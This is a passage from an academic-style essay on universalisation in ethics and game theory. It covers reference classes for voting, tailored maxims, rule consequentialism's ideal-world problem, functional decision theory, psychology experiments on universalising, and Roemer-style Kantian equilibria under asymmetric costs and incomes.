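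This makes it hard to use the theory to justify the convictions it matches. Suppose a friend asks Molly why she should vote, and she replies that many other supporters' choices depend on hers in the relevant sense. If she chose that sense because it implies that she should vote, she has only restated her conviction.

A defender can reply that ethical theories often have to rely on judgments about cases for support. If one setting of *sim* led to acceptable verdicts about voting, boycotts and many other cases, it would explain what those cases have in common and commit its defender to verdicts about cases she hasn't considered. That would support her theory, but only if she kept the same setting when it led to an unwelcome verdict. Nobody has yet specified a setting precisely enough to test.

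The reply doesn't help an agent who wants only to achieve her own goals. Aomame cooperates because she expects more money, and her convictions about free-riding have no bearing on whether her opponent will cooperate. If Molly counts 10,000 supporters as relevantly similar because she thinks free-riding is wrong, but only 20 people's choices vary with hers, she will value voting at 99 when it is worth −0.80. In a theory of instrumental rationality, *sim* therefore has to describe how choices actually depend on one another. An agent who gets it wrong can waste her effort or be open to exploitation.

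### Maxims that are too narrow or too broad

Moral philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked which maxim an agent should imagine everyone following, since the same act can pass the test under one maxim and fail it under another. Tomasik, in *Interpreting the Categorical Imperative*, describes a Californian whose district is so reliably Democratic that his vote is worth almost nothing. He could stay at home, earn some extra money and give it to campaigns that get Democrats to the polls in closer races, at a cost of perhaps $50 to $500 per vote. If every Democrat followed the maxim "donate instead of voting", the party would get no votes, so donating fails the test. If they all followed the maxim "donate if that will produce more votes than voting yourself", high earners would donate until the campaigns had more money than they could use well, and everyone else would vote, so donating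 passes.

Tomasik borrows another example from the blogger Scott Alexander. A policewoman who arrests a robber may be following the maxim that police officers should arrest robbers. But her act also fits the maxims that everyone should arrest robbers, that she should arrest this particular robber, and that everyone should arrest everyone else.

An agent can exploit this freedom by tailoring a maxim to herself. If Molly universalises "Stephen's supporters who live at my address may stay at home", Stephen loses only one vote. In *Solving the ideal worlds problem*, Perl excludes such rules with a Generality Requirement, under which "because it's me" can never be a basic justification. John Rawls ruled out proper names and "rigged definite descriptions", and R. M. Hare thought such a requirement should also exclude words such as "I" and "here".

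Banning certain words isn't enough, because Molly could write a maxim that picks her out by her height, date of birth and shoe size without using her name. To reject that maxim, we have to say that shoe size is irrelevant to whether someone should vote. This is easy to accept, but it is a judgment about relevant similarity, and we have to make it before we can apply the test. Perl leaves the exact limits of the requirement open and would settle them by which version gives the most acceptable moral verdicts overall. He suggests that a rule about torturing dinosaurs is too specific, but admits that if the concept of a dinosaur is too specific, the concept of a human being probably is as well.

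Broad maxims rule out harmless acts, such as sitting in a canoe that would sink if everyone boarded it. The philosopher Brad Hooker avoids this result by asking what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the act, since few people want to sit in any particular canoe. The answer then depends on what people want. If a beautiful beach has few visitors, they can all feel free to take a pebble without damaging it. If the beach becomes popular, the same freedom ruins it. A moral rule that people learn in childhood may no longer be suitable after such a change, and a rule with enough conditions to cover both cases is harder to teach. Under generalised act consequentialism, the agent instead uses her present beliefs about how many similar people will want a pebble.

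An act consequentialist might propose the maxim "do whatever has the best expected consequences" and say that she would be glad if everyone adopted it. Hare complained that Kant seemed to assume that maxims must be very simple, when people could will many that are more qualified. If this maxim is admissible, universalising it does not change act-by-act reasoning, so Whiff and Poof can both follow it and still fail to push.

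### When two agents run the same procedure

Tomasik thinks decision theory can clarify the question by replacing the maxim with the algorithm the agent runs when she decides. He concedes that it is still unclear which algorithm that is, and that many algorithms contribute to a single choice, but he considers this approach much more concrete than asking which maxim an act expresses.

Levinstein and Soares (2020) link agents who implement the same mathematical function, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, so we have to know which function each agent implements. Their paper is *Cheating Death in Damascus*. MacAskill (2019) objects in *A critique of functional decision theory* that the theory is deeply indeterminate. Wolfgang Schwarz also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's account is wrong. He refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*.

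A small change to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much can depend on the description. Suppose Aomame cooperates by pressing the left of two buttons, while her twin's panel is a mirror image, so that the twin cooperates by pressing the right. There are two ways to describe what they have in common:

- If their shared output is "left" or "right", one of them always cooperates while the other defects. Aomame gets nothing if the output is "left" and $10 if it is "right", so she should press right and defect.
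- If their shared output is "cooperate" or "defect", she gets $5 for cooperating and $1 for defecting, so she should press left and cooperate.

A defender of FDT can reply that the facts determine which of these descriptions is correct. If the twin would press the other button when the labels were swapped, the twin is responding to the payoffs, and the second description is correct. If the twin would press left regardless of the labels, the first is correct. An experimenter could test this by swapping the labels, without any theory of logical counterfactuals.

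This reply works well for near-copies but less well for a crowd of voters. Suppose Molly votes after calculating the odds, a second supporter votes from a sense of duty, and a third copies a neighbour. All three respond to the same news about the election by voting, so at a coarse level they compute the same function. But if Molly's calculation had come out differently, the dutiful supporter would still have voted. Two agents therefore have to share both their output and the part of their reasoning that could have gone the other way. FDT does not yet specify how much of that reasoning they must share.

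*Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* responds that CDT has unsettled details too, particularly in cases where leaning towards an option gives the agent evidence against choosing it. That is true, but CDT can give Molly an answer in an ordinary election without settling those details, while FDT needs a measure of similarity to do so.

### How many people follow the rules

Rule consequentialists have to decide how many people to imagine following a rule. They hold that an act is right if it is permitted by the rules whose general adoption would have the best consequences. If "general" means universal, pacifism looks like a good rule even for a lone pacifist among aggressors. Derek Parfit called this kind of difficulty the ideal-world objection.

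As with Whiff and Poof, adding a condition doesn't help. Podgorski explains in *Wouldn't it be Nice?* (2018) that "be a pacifist unless someone else is violent first, in which case defend people" has the same results as plain pacifism if everyone complies, because nobody is ever violent first. But a rule that replaces "defend people" with "kill as many people as you can" also has the same results if everyone complies.

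Hooker instead evaluates a moral code by supposing that 90% of each new generation internalises it. The remaining 10% make it worthwhile to include rules about deterrence and punishment, which would be a burden with no benefit if there were nobody to deter. The figure is hard to defend. Michael Ridge said it seemed to be "pulled out of thin air", and Hooker himself worried about what counts as an overwhelming majority. Ridge proposed judging a code by its average value over all rates of acceptance. Holly Smith asked why every rate should count when only one will occur. She suggested judging each code at the rate where it does best, though she did not finally endorse the idea.

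These methods can all give different answers. The table gives invented values for four codes at four rates of acceptance and, for simplicity, averages over only those four rates.

| Code | 30% | 60% | 90% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 2.75 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 3.75 |

Universal acceptance favours code A, Hooker's rate favours B, Ridge's average favours C and Smith's best single rate favours D. Even a fixed rate doesn't specify who the exceptions are, which also matters. Podgorski gives the example of a rule that the richest 10% should donate half their income. If 90% of people accept it, the result depends heavily on whether the other 10% are the richest or the poorest.

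Dale Miller avoids specifying an acceptance rate by asking which code it would be best to teach to everyone. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* objects that Molly isn't wondering about the education of the next generation when she asks what would happen if everyone stayed at home. Generalised act consequentialism does not need an acceptance rate either. The agent supposes that similar agents choose as she does and that everyone else acts as she expects. But she still has to decide which agents count as similar, so setting *sim* raises the same difficulty that Hooker had with his 90% rate.

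### Podgorski's distant worlds

Podgorski argues that more realistic rates cannot save rule consequentialism. He imagines indestructible devices that do nothing until a very specific condition holds. When it does, a "goodmine" produces enormous benefits and a "badmine" produces enormous harm.

Suppose the rule is to do a jumping jack every day at noon. A goodmine will go off, with wonderful results, if everyone follows the rule, and a badmine will go off, with disastrous results, if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while others don't follow it. A theory that considers only universal compliance requires the jumping jack even in a world where most people ignore the rule and the jumping jack would set off the badmine.

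Some of these devices are "duds", whose conditions are so remote that nothing the agent does could set them off or make it harder for others to avoid setting them off. Podgorski thinks duds obviously should make no difference to what anyone ought to do. But suppose a badmine would do 1,000 units of harm if exactly 60% of people accepted code C, and actual acceptance will never be near 60%. C's average in the table falls from 6 to −244, and Ridge's method now favours code B. A dud at 90% would likewise change the verdict of Hooker's method. Someone can change any such theory's verdict by attaching a device to whatever pattern of behaviour the theory evaluates, even if that pattern never occurs.

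Podgorski's target is any theory that judges an individual's acts by considering worlds that differ from ours in more than what is up to her. Whether this includes FDT depends on what is up to Molly. Suppose a badmine will go off only if she and 199 similar supporters all stay at home. A causal decision theorist who is sure that the other 199 will vote regards it as a dud. If the 200 choices depend on one procedure, a defender of FDT can say that it is not a dud, because it would go off if the procedure yielded "stay at home". The defender can't say this if Molly included the other supporters only to match her moral convictions, because their choices may then have no connection with hers. The badmine still changes her verdict in that case.

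### Crediting rules with the good that people actually do

Perl accepts Podgorski's argument against existing forms of rule consequentialism and tries to remove imaginary worlds altogether. *Solving the ideal worlds problem* credits a rule with an actual good, or blames it for an actual harm, to the extent that acts the rule classifies as right cause that good or harm. The best sufficiently general rules then determine what is right. Duds no longer matter because they cause nothing.

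Perl applies this to a sheriff who can stop a mob from hanging five people by framing one innocent person. A rule that permits framing is credited with the four extra lives that a successful frame-up saves. A rule that requires fair trials is credited with public trust in the courts, which many fair trials together sustain and no single frame-up would destroy. Perl assumes that this trust is worth more than everything gained by framing people, so the second rule is better.

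The answer relies on the Generality Requirement. Without it, the best rule would be "I may frame people and everyone else must hold fair trials", which would get credit for both the lives saved and the trust preserved. So Perl still has to solve the problem of tailored maxims to solve the problem of imaginary worlds.

Perl's proposal does better with Smith's case of a river that stays healthy if at least 90% of the factories beside it send their waste elsewhere. Suppose most of them already pollute it. A factory owner who sends her waste elsewhere pays to do so without saving the river, but a theory that assumes general compliance seems to require it. Perl's view counts the money saved in favour of a rule that permits dumping when one reasonably believes the river is already lost, and doesn't credit the stricter rule with a clean river that does not exist. If enough of the other factories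 are keeping the river clean, though, dumping is wrong even when one owner's waste would make no difference.

Ignoring possible goods makes it hard to criticise a group that has settled on an inferior pattern. If Whiff and Poof both leave their buttons alone, the view counts the 6 they achieve in favour of doing so and ignores the 10 they could have achieved by both pushing. Perl suggests that some versions of the view could include patterns with a reasonable chance of becoming actual. That might help if either agent were likely to change, but a universalisability test was originally attractive because it could recommend pushing even when neither was.

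### Experiments on when people universalise

Psychologists have studied which agents people include when they apply this kind of test. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, told participants about 20 holidaymakers who fish in the same lake. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. There is no harm if fewer than three people use it, but the fish population will collapse if more than seven do. One of the holidaymakers, John, wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

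In one version, none of the others is interested in the hook. In the other, all 19 would like to use it but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish. John's act has the same effect in both versions, yet 76% of participants found it morally acceptable when nobody else was interested, compared with 44% when everyone was. Levine and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online for this study and excluded 394 who failed questions about the story, including whether they accepted that the others would not use the hook.

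Participants might have inferred from the others' restraint that there was a social norm against the hook. In a second study, with 250 people after exclusions, all the others were interested in the hook but did not use it because they were committed to traditional fishing. Levine and colleagues varied only whether widespread use would harm the fish. When it would not, 93% of participants judged John's use of the hook acceptable, compared with 51% when it would. A norm against the hook would have been equally strong in both versions.

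A third study examined whose welfare mattered. John now ran a tour boat and could use a new motor oil. If too many people used it, the fish would die, but his own profits would not suffer. Participants still judged his act less acceptable when the fishermen also wanted the oil (42%, against 71% when they did not). Participants were considering the effects on everyone who used the lake, not only whether John's plan would defeat itself if others copied it.

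In all these studies, the reference class consists of the people who would do the act if they felt free to. This explains why nobody thinks it wrong to become a dentist, although society would collapse if everyone did. Levine and colleagues express the idea as a formula for the probability that someone judges the act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>τ(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + β</sup>)

Here *n* is the number of interested people, *U*(*n*) is the total welfare if they all act, and *U*(0) is the total if none do. The parameter τ measures how strongly the difference between these totals affects the judgment, and β represents a general tendency to approve or disapprove.

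To test the formula, Levine and colleagues asked 350 people about six different numbers of interested holidaymakers, from 0 to 19. For some participants the harm began after four people used the hook, and for others after ten. John's act was accepted every time by 55% of participants and rejected every time by 18%. The judgments of the other 27% varied, and their approval fell most sharply around the point where the harm began. The formula fitted this group closely with the same τ and β for both thresholds, and more closely when it used other participants' ratings of how bad each outcome would be. But the researchers fitted it only to people whose answers varied, so the close fit does not show how common such reasoning is.

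They also interviewed children aged 4 to 11 in a Boston park, using stories such as one about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path. On the first story they heard, children were more likely to approve if no other child wanted a stone. But most gave the same answer to both versions. Of the 37 who changed their answer, 26 changed it in the direction universalising predicts and 11 in the opposite direction.

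These are judgments about what is morally acceptable for someone else, and the participants had nothing to gain or lose. They cannot show that universalising is rational. Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected, and that didn't show that defecting is rational either. The judgments also leave the problem of description unsolved. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how people get from John's one act to the rule "everybody may use the hook", when his act fits "everybody named John may use the hook" equally well.

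The results do make it harder to set *sim* by appealing to "our" moral convictions, since people disagreed about John even when they accepted the same facts. The results may also help an agent estimate how many others reason as she does, though judgments about a fishing story are only indirect evidence about voters. Suppose 300 of Stephen's supporters are undecided about whether to vote, and 27% of them would decide by universalising. Molly's reference class would then contain 81 people, and with the figures used earlier she should stay at home.

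## Universalising when agents' positions differ

Once Molly has decided whose choices to consider together with her own, she can easily say what they would all be doing, since each of them either votes or stays at home. This is harder when the agents have different options, costs or goals. Doing "the same" about pollution could mean that a rich country and a poor one cut the same number of tonnes, cut by the same percentage or spend the same amount of money. Someone has to choose between these before the test can give a verdict.

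Agents with identical options may still prescribe different actions for everyone if their goals differ. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, discusses a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. If both choose S, the first gets 3 and the second gets 2. So the first player would prescribe S for everyone and the second would prescribe B. If each follows her own prescription, they get 1 each. They could average 2.5 each by tossing a fair coin and both choosing B on heads and S on tails, and Istrate suggests that the players might well agree to call this protocol Kantian. But both must act on the same toss, so they have to share some information, which Aomame and her twin cannot do.

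### Scaling everyone's action by the same factor

The economist John Roemer (2010) proposed comparing changes instead of actions. Under his rule of Kantian optimisation, a player asks whether she would like everyone to change what they are doing in the same way. In the main version, everyone multiplies their action by the same factor. A profile of actions (*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>) is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every factor *r* ≥ 0,

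*u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>) ≥ *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*rx*<sub>1</sub>, …, *rx*<sub>*n*</sub>)

The link with Kant's own formula is loose, because each player is only asking which common change would pay her best.

A small public-good game shows how the rule works. It is a special case of one in Sloev and Lianos (2026), *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*. Ada contributes *x*<sub>1</sub> and Ben contributes *x*<sub>2</sub>. Both enjoy the total, and each bears the cost of their own contribution, so each gets

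*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>²/2

In the Nash equilibrium, each contributes 1 and gets 1.5. Contributing 1 is best for each whatever the other does, because any further contribution would reduce their own payoff. If they universalise, they ask what would happen if both contributions were multiplied by *r*. Starting from 1 each, they would both get 2*r* − *r*²/2, which is highest when *r* is 2, so both would prefer that everyone double their contribution. Starting from 2 each, they would both get 4*r* − 2*r*², which is highest when *r* is 1, so contributing 2 each is a Kantian equilibrium, in which each gets 2.

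Now suppose that contributing costs Ben four times as much, so that his cost is 2*x*<sub>2</sub>². Ada would like both of them to contribute 2, while Ben would like both to contribute 0.5, so there is no single contribution that both want everyone to make. Roemer (2018) points out that when players have different preferences, there is generally no equilibrium in which everyone takes the one action they all want everyone to take.

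This example does have a multiplicative equilibrium, in which Ada contributes 1.5 and Ben 0.75. If both multiplied their contributions by *r*, each would get 2.25*r* − 1.125*r*². This is highest at *r* = 1, so neither wants both contributions to change by a common factor. Roemer also defines an additive version, in which agents consider everyone adding or subtracting the same amount. In that equilibrium, Ada contributes 2 and Ben 0.5.

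| | Ada contributes | Ben contributes | Ada gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Multiplicative Kantian | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Additive Kantian | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The additive version gives the larger total, but Ada does worse in it than in the Nash equilibrium. In the multiplicative version, she receives the whole gain, and Ben receives nothing extra even though he triples his contribution. If his costs were nine times Ada's, he would do worse than in the Nash equilibrium, with a payoff of about 0.89 instead of 1.06.

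### When a Kantian equilibrium is efficient

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Roemer proved that both multiplicative and additive Kantian equilibria are Pareto efficient if the game is strictly monotone. A game is strictly monotone if every player's payoff always rises when others increase their actions, as with contributions to a public good, or always falls, as when people fish in the same lake.

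For the multiplicative proof, suppose *x* is a Kantian equilibrium in which everyone contributes something, and let *y* be a different profile. Let *r* be the largest ratio of any player's contribution in *y* to her contribution in *x*, and consider a player with that ratio. If everyone scaled *x* by *r*, she would contribute exactly as much as in *y*, and everyone else would contribute at least as much as in *y*. She therefore likes the scaled profile at least as much as *y*. Since *x* is a Kantian equilibrium, she doesn't prefer the scaled profile to *x*, so she doesn't prefer *y* to *x* either. She is strictly worse off under *y* unless *y* is *x* scaled by *r*, in which case nobody prefers *y* to *x*.

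The proof works only if everyone contributes something. If Ada and Ben both contribute nothing, multiplying their contributions by any factor changes nothing, so they are in a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium that is inefficient. The result also covers only actions that players choose with certainty. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, note that profiles in which players randomise can be better for everyone, as in the variant of Aomame's dilemma where a lone defector gets $12.

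Roemer distinguishes Kantian cooperation from altruism because each Kantian has ordinary preferences and compares outcomes by her own payoff. Players can do worse if they simply serve one another. In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) study Berge equilibrium, in which each player's opponents choose whatever is best for that player. With equal costs, Ada and Ben would both contribute as much as they could, since each always benefits when the other contributes more. If the maximum were 4, each would have a payoff of zero.

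### Facing someone who does not universalise

If Ada is a Kantian in the earlier game with equal costs, and Ben contributes 1 whatever she does, she looks for a contribution *x*<sub>1</sub> at which she would not want both contributions scaled up or down together. This requires *x*<sub>1</sub>² = *x*<sub>1</sub> + 1, so she contributes about 1.62. She gets about 1.31 and Ben gets about 2.12. She could have got 1.5 by contributing 1.

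Ada loses because she assumes in her test that Ben's contribution would grow with hers, and it would not. Under FDT, she should instead contribute 2 if Ben's choice depends on the output of a procedure they share, and 1 if his choice is independent of hers. Roemer maintains that Kantian optimisation is not irrational, but the equilibrium condition does not take into account whether the other players' choices depend on one's own. Istrate reports that the philosopher Jon Elster thought the approach rested on magical thinking, since agents act as if they could influence what is outside their control. Istrate responds that people do reason this way, whether or not they should. That is a reason to study Kantian behaviour, but it gives Ada no reason to accept 1.31.

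Sloev and Lianos show that Ada can avoid the loss by applying the same test from a different starting point. She scales only what each player gives beyond the 1 that a self-interested player would give anyway, rather than whole contributions. Ben's extra contribution is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any factor, so Ada's test holds his conduct fixed. She also contributes 1, and they get 1.5 each. If Ben is a Kantian too, an extra contribution of 1 from each passes the test, and they get 2 each.

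In this version Kantians never do worse than self-interested players, and they do better whenever they meet one another. If a proportion *p* of the population is Kantian and people meet at random, a Kantian averages 1.5 + 0.5*p* while a self-interested player gets 1.5. But two Kantians who make no extra contribution also pass the test, for the same reason that zero contributions passed the original one. Sloev and Lianos assume that players select the better equilibrium. They also assume that players can see each other's type, so their Kantian behaves much like David Gauthier's conditional co-operator, who co-operates only with those disposed to do the same. Without that assumption, Ada could mistake a self-interested Ben for a Kantian, contribute 2 and get only 1.

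### Homo moralis

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull allow for people who universalise only to a degree. Their *Homo moralis* maximises a weighted average of her actual payoff and the payoff she would get if the other player did likewise:

(1 − *k*) × *u*(*x*, *y*) + *k* × *u*(*x*, *x*)

*x* is her action, *y* is the other player's, and *k* runs from 0 (purely self-interested) to 1 (purely universalising). In the equal-cost game she contributes 1 + *k*, whatever the other player does. Two people with *k* = 0.5 each contribute 1.5 and get 1.875. Against a self-interested partner, she gets 1.5 − *k*²/2 and the partner gets 1.5 + *k*, so a small amount of universalising reduces her payoff very little.

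The formula is the same as the expected payoff of someone who thinks the other player will copy her with probability *k*. But *Homo moralis* need not believe that anyone is copying her. The weight *k* describes what she cares about, so someone with these preferences can still choose by causal decision theory.

Alger and Weibull found an evolutionary basis for such preferences. *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo, 2026) summarises their result as showing that only the preferences of *Homo moralis* are stable when people do not know each other's preferences and matching is assortative. Matching is assortative when people tend to meet others of their own type, for instance because relatives live near one another.

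The equal-cost game shows why. Suppose that almost everyone contributes *x* and a few mutants contribute *y*. A mutant meets another mutant with probability *s*, and otherwise meets a typical member of the population. Her average payoff is

(1 + *s*)*y* + (1 − *s*)*x* − *y*²/2

This is highest when *y* = 1 + *s*. If everyone already contributes 1 + *s*, no mutant can do better, and a population that contributes any other amount can be invaded. Selection therefore favours people who behave as if *k* equalled *s*. If matching is completely random, *s* is 0 and selection favours pure self-interest.

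In this model, universalising spreads only to the extent that people tend to have partners like themselves. Evidential decision theorists similarly require that a match be likely enough. The result may explain why people universalise, but it doesn't show that an individual is right to do so, because once Ada has met her partner, contributing 1 still brings her more than any other amount.

It is hard to tell from behaviour whether someone is universalising. An altruist who adds a fraction *a* of Ben's payoff to her own contributes 1 + *a* in the equal-cost game, the same as *Homo moralis* when *k* = *a*. In other games the two behave differently. Suppose Aomame knows that the other player has cooperated, so she can get $10 by defecting or $5 by cooperating. She cooperates as *Homo moralis* if *k* is above 5/9, but as an altruist only if she cares more about the other player's money than about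 her own.

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, ran a laboratory experiment on social dilemmas to estimate how much weight people give to each kind of concern. They fitted a model of preferences to each subject's choices and to the group as a whole. Subjects varied considerably, but two or three types described the group well. Every type had a Kantian concern, and the types differed in their attitudes to ending up ahead of or behind the other player. The 2021 draft described the types differently, with one type combining Kantian morality with a dislike of inequality and a second combining it with spite.

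People who universalise still risk meeting partners who do not. Istrate cites a study by Fischbacher and colleagues in which 30–40% of people had purely self-regarding preferences in a public-good game.

*Homo moralis* has a fixed degree of morality, whereas *Universalizing and the we* (Studtmann and Gouri Suresh, 2021) models agents who choose whether to reason in a Kantian way. Those who do get a psychic payoff equal to that of mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the other player does. On Aomame's figures, this would be worth $5 to her even if the other player defected and left her with no money. Defecting would give her an expected 1 + 9*q* dollars, where *q* is the probability that the other player cooperates. If she compared only these two amounts, she would adopt Kantian reasoning when *q* was below 4/9, and her reason to do so would be strongest when she thought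 the other player least likely to cooperate. The psychic payoff makes cooperating attractive by adding something to her goals, so it doesn't help someone who wants only the money.

### Relabelling the actions

Nash equilibria do not depend on how one describes the players' options. If Ada changes her contribution while Ben's stays the same, it doesn't matter whether she measures it in hours, pounds or units of output. Sher (2020), in *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium*, objects that Kantian equilibria can change under such a relabelling even though the available outcomes and payoffs are the same. Preferences alone therefore do not determine what a Kantian should do, and she also needs a morally privileged way of measuring actions.

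Sloev and Lianos (2026) show in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* that the problem arises in ordinary cases. Two countries each benefit from the total reduction in pollution and pay for their own share of it. Reducing pollution by *q* costs 0.2 × (e<sup>*q*</sup> − 1) for country 1 and 0.5 × (e<sup>*q*</sup> − 1) for country 2. "Everyone does proportionally more" could mean that each country scales up its reduction or that each scales up its spending. Each pair in the table lists country 1's figure first.

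| | Reductions | Spending | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.61 and 0.69 | 0.80 and 0.50 | 1.50 and 1.80 |
| Scaling reductions | 2.15 and 1.56 | 1.52 and 1.88 | 2.19 and 1.83 |
| Scaling spending | 2.23 and 1.46 | 1.66 and 1.66 | 2.03 and 2.03 |

Both countries do better than in the Nash equilibrium under either description, but country 1 prefers to scale reductions and country 2 prefers to scale spending. Each can sincerely claim to ask what would happen if everyone did their part.

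The choice of description doesn't always matter. In Ada and Ben's game, the cost of a contribution is proportional to its square, so doubling both contributions is the same as quadrupling both costs. They get the same multiplicative equilibrium whether they scale contributions or costs, even when Ben's costs are higher than Ada's. Sloev and Lianos also show that relabelling every player's choices in the same way doesn't change the equilibrium condition if the players all choose the same positive amount. The difficulty is therefore easy to miss in symmetric examples.

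Roemer accepts Sher's point but does not see it as merely a defect. He thinks people who cooperate have to identify the relevant symmetry in their situation, and that the way a model describes their actions is part of its moral content. This is a reasonable account of how people cooperate, but it means they need some idea of fair shares before they can apply the test. The mirror-image panels of Aomame and her twin raised a similar difficulty, but in that case a fact about how the twin would respond to swapped labels could settle which description was right. There may be no such fact about the two countries, because they may have no decision procedure in common.

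A player who can choose the description can exploit that freedom. In Sloev and Lianos's *Moral Geometry* (2026), a Kantian firm publicly commits to a scale before competing with a self-interested firm. If the firms choose quantities and the Kantian firm scales the quantities themselves, it produces nothing and its rival supplies the whole market. A better scale can bring its profit as close as it likes to the Nash equilibrium level, but not above it. If the firms choose prices, scaling the prices themselves earns the Kantian firm 42.86, compared with 44.44 in the Nash equilibrium. A suitable scale raises this to about 44.64, because the rival raises its own price when it expects the Kantian firm to charge more. The firm gains by committing to a price that favours it, much as a tailored maxim would let Molly stay at home with a clear conscience.

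### Unequal incomes

Different descriptions can also set rich and poor against each other. In Grillo's example, a poorer person with an income of 1 and a richer person with an income of 3 each divide their income between a public good and private consumption. Each person's payoff is the total amount of the public good multiplied by their own private consumption. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) uses payoffs that rank outcomes the same way, and compares scaling contributions with scaling consumption.

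| | Poorer contributes | Richer contributes | Poorer gets | Richer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Scaling contributions | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Scaling consumption (equal consumption) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal gains over Nash | 0.1875 | 1.8125 | 1.625 | 2.375 |

When they scale contributions, each gives half their income. The poorer person then does worse than in the Nash equilibrium, where the richer one pays for everything. Sloev and Lianos prove that with these preferences the poorer person gains from scaling contributions only if the richer one's income is less than 1.25 times theirs. The richer person always gains. If the ratio is only slightly above 1.25, the richer person can make cooperation worthwhile for both by first giving the poorer one some money.

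Scaling consumption suits the poorer person better. Sloev and Lianos state that the richer person also prefers the equal-consumption outcome to the Nash equilibrium, but likes scaling contributions more. This is true only if the richer person's income is no more than about 2.4 times the poorer person's. In Grillo's example, the richer person gets 2 from the equal-consumption outcome and 2.25 from the Nash equilibrium.

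Scaling consumption also doesn't determine how consumption is divided. With incomes of 1 and 3, total private consumption must be 2, but any feasible split passes the test, including one that leaves the poorer person with almost nothing. Sloev and Lianos describe a sequence in which people first decide whether to cooperate, then choose what to scale, and then may have to bargain over the split. If the poorer person expects to do badly at a later stage, they may refuse to cooperate.

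### Dividing the gains

Requiring efficiency does little to narrow the choice. In *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) consider games that meet conditions much like those of Roemer's theorem. They prove that for any efficient outcome in which every player takes some positive action, one can find minimum actions for the players that make the outcome a Kantian equilibrium when they scale only what they do above the minimum.

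For example, with equal costs it is efficient for Ada to contribute 3 and Ben 1.5, which gives Ada a payoff of 0 and Ben 3.375. If Ada's minimum is 2.5 and Ben's is 0.5, Ada contributes 0.5 above her minimum and Ben contributes 1 above his. Neither would gain if both scaled these extra amounts by the same factor. Ada therefore passes the test with a payoff of 0, although she would get 1.5 if they both ignored it. Sloev and Lianos regard this flexibility as an advantage because a society can choose whichever efficient outcome it considers fair and then support it as a Kantian equilibrium, but the universalisability test does not help the society choose.

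Grillo starts instead from how the gains are divided. He treats two people's strategies as alike if, when played together, they give both people the same gain over the Nash equilibrium. Each person then asks which strategy would be best if the other played one that was alike. Both want the shared gain to be as large as possible, so they agree. In the income example, each gains 0.125. Unlike the people who scale contributions, both are better off than if they had not universalised. Under Grillo's rule, nobody is worse off than in the Nash equilibrium, and the outcome is efficient under standard assumptions about which payoffs are possible.

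The drawback is that equal gains require comparing one person's utility with another's. Rescaling one person's utilities makes no difference in expected utility theory. But in Grillo's example, multiplying the richer person's utilities by ten would raise their gain from 0.125 to 1.25, so the two gains would no longer be equal. To equalise them, the poorer person would have to receive ten-elevenths of the benefit, measured in the original units.

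Grillo can avoid the comparison by letting people agree on a target, which can be any efficient outcome that is better for everyone than the Nash equilibrium. They then count strategies as alike if these bring everyone the same fraction of the way to the target, with each person's progress measured on their own utility scale. Each person will want to go the whole way. But as Grillo acknowledges, agreeing on a target already requires some coordination, and once people have agreed, universalising adds only a reason to carry out the agreement.

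Starting from the Nash equilibrium has a similar benefit for Roemer's test. If Ben has quadruple costs, and he and Ada scale only what they contribute above their Nash amounts, they reach an efficient outcome in which Ada gets about 0.95 and Ben about 1.44. Both gain, because scaling the extra contributions to zero would return them to the Nash equilibrium, and each prefers not to do that. Equal gains would instead give Ada about 0.99 and Ben about 1.37. Someone might also reject the starting point, since the Nash equilibrium can favour whoever loses least if nobody cooperates.

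People who want to universalise from different positions therefore have to agree on what counts as doing the same, where to start from and how to divide what they gain. They also need a way to choose between equally good answers. Istrate shows that if several common actions are equally good and players choose between them at random, the expected payoff can fall to a small fraction of the best payoff. With three players and four such actions, the fraction can be as low as one-sixteenth.

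Players can settle the division by choosing a rule before anyone knows which position they will occupy. Alger and Weibull handle asymmetric games this way, supposing that each player is equally likely to be given each role. Suppose Ada does not yet know whether her costs will be low or four times as high, so she chooses a policy that sets a contribution for each role. The best policy for everyone to follow is to contribute 2 when costs are low and 0.5 when they are high, which is worth 1.25 on average, compared with about 0.94 in the Nash equilibrium. If she then learns that her costs are low, she gets 0.5 when both players follow the policy, compared with 0.75 if both had ignored it.

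## Keeping to the best policy after learning the facts

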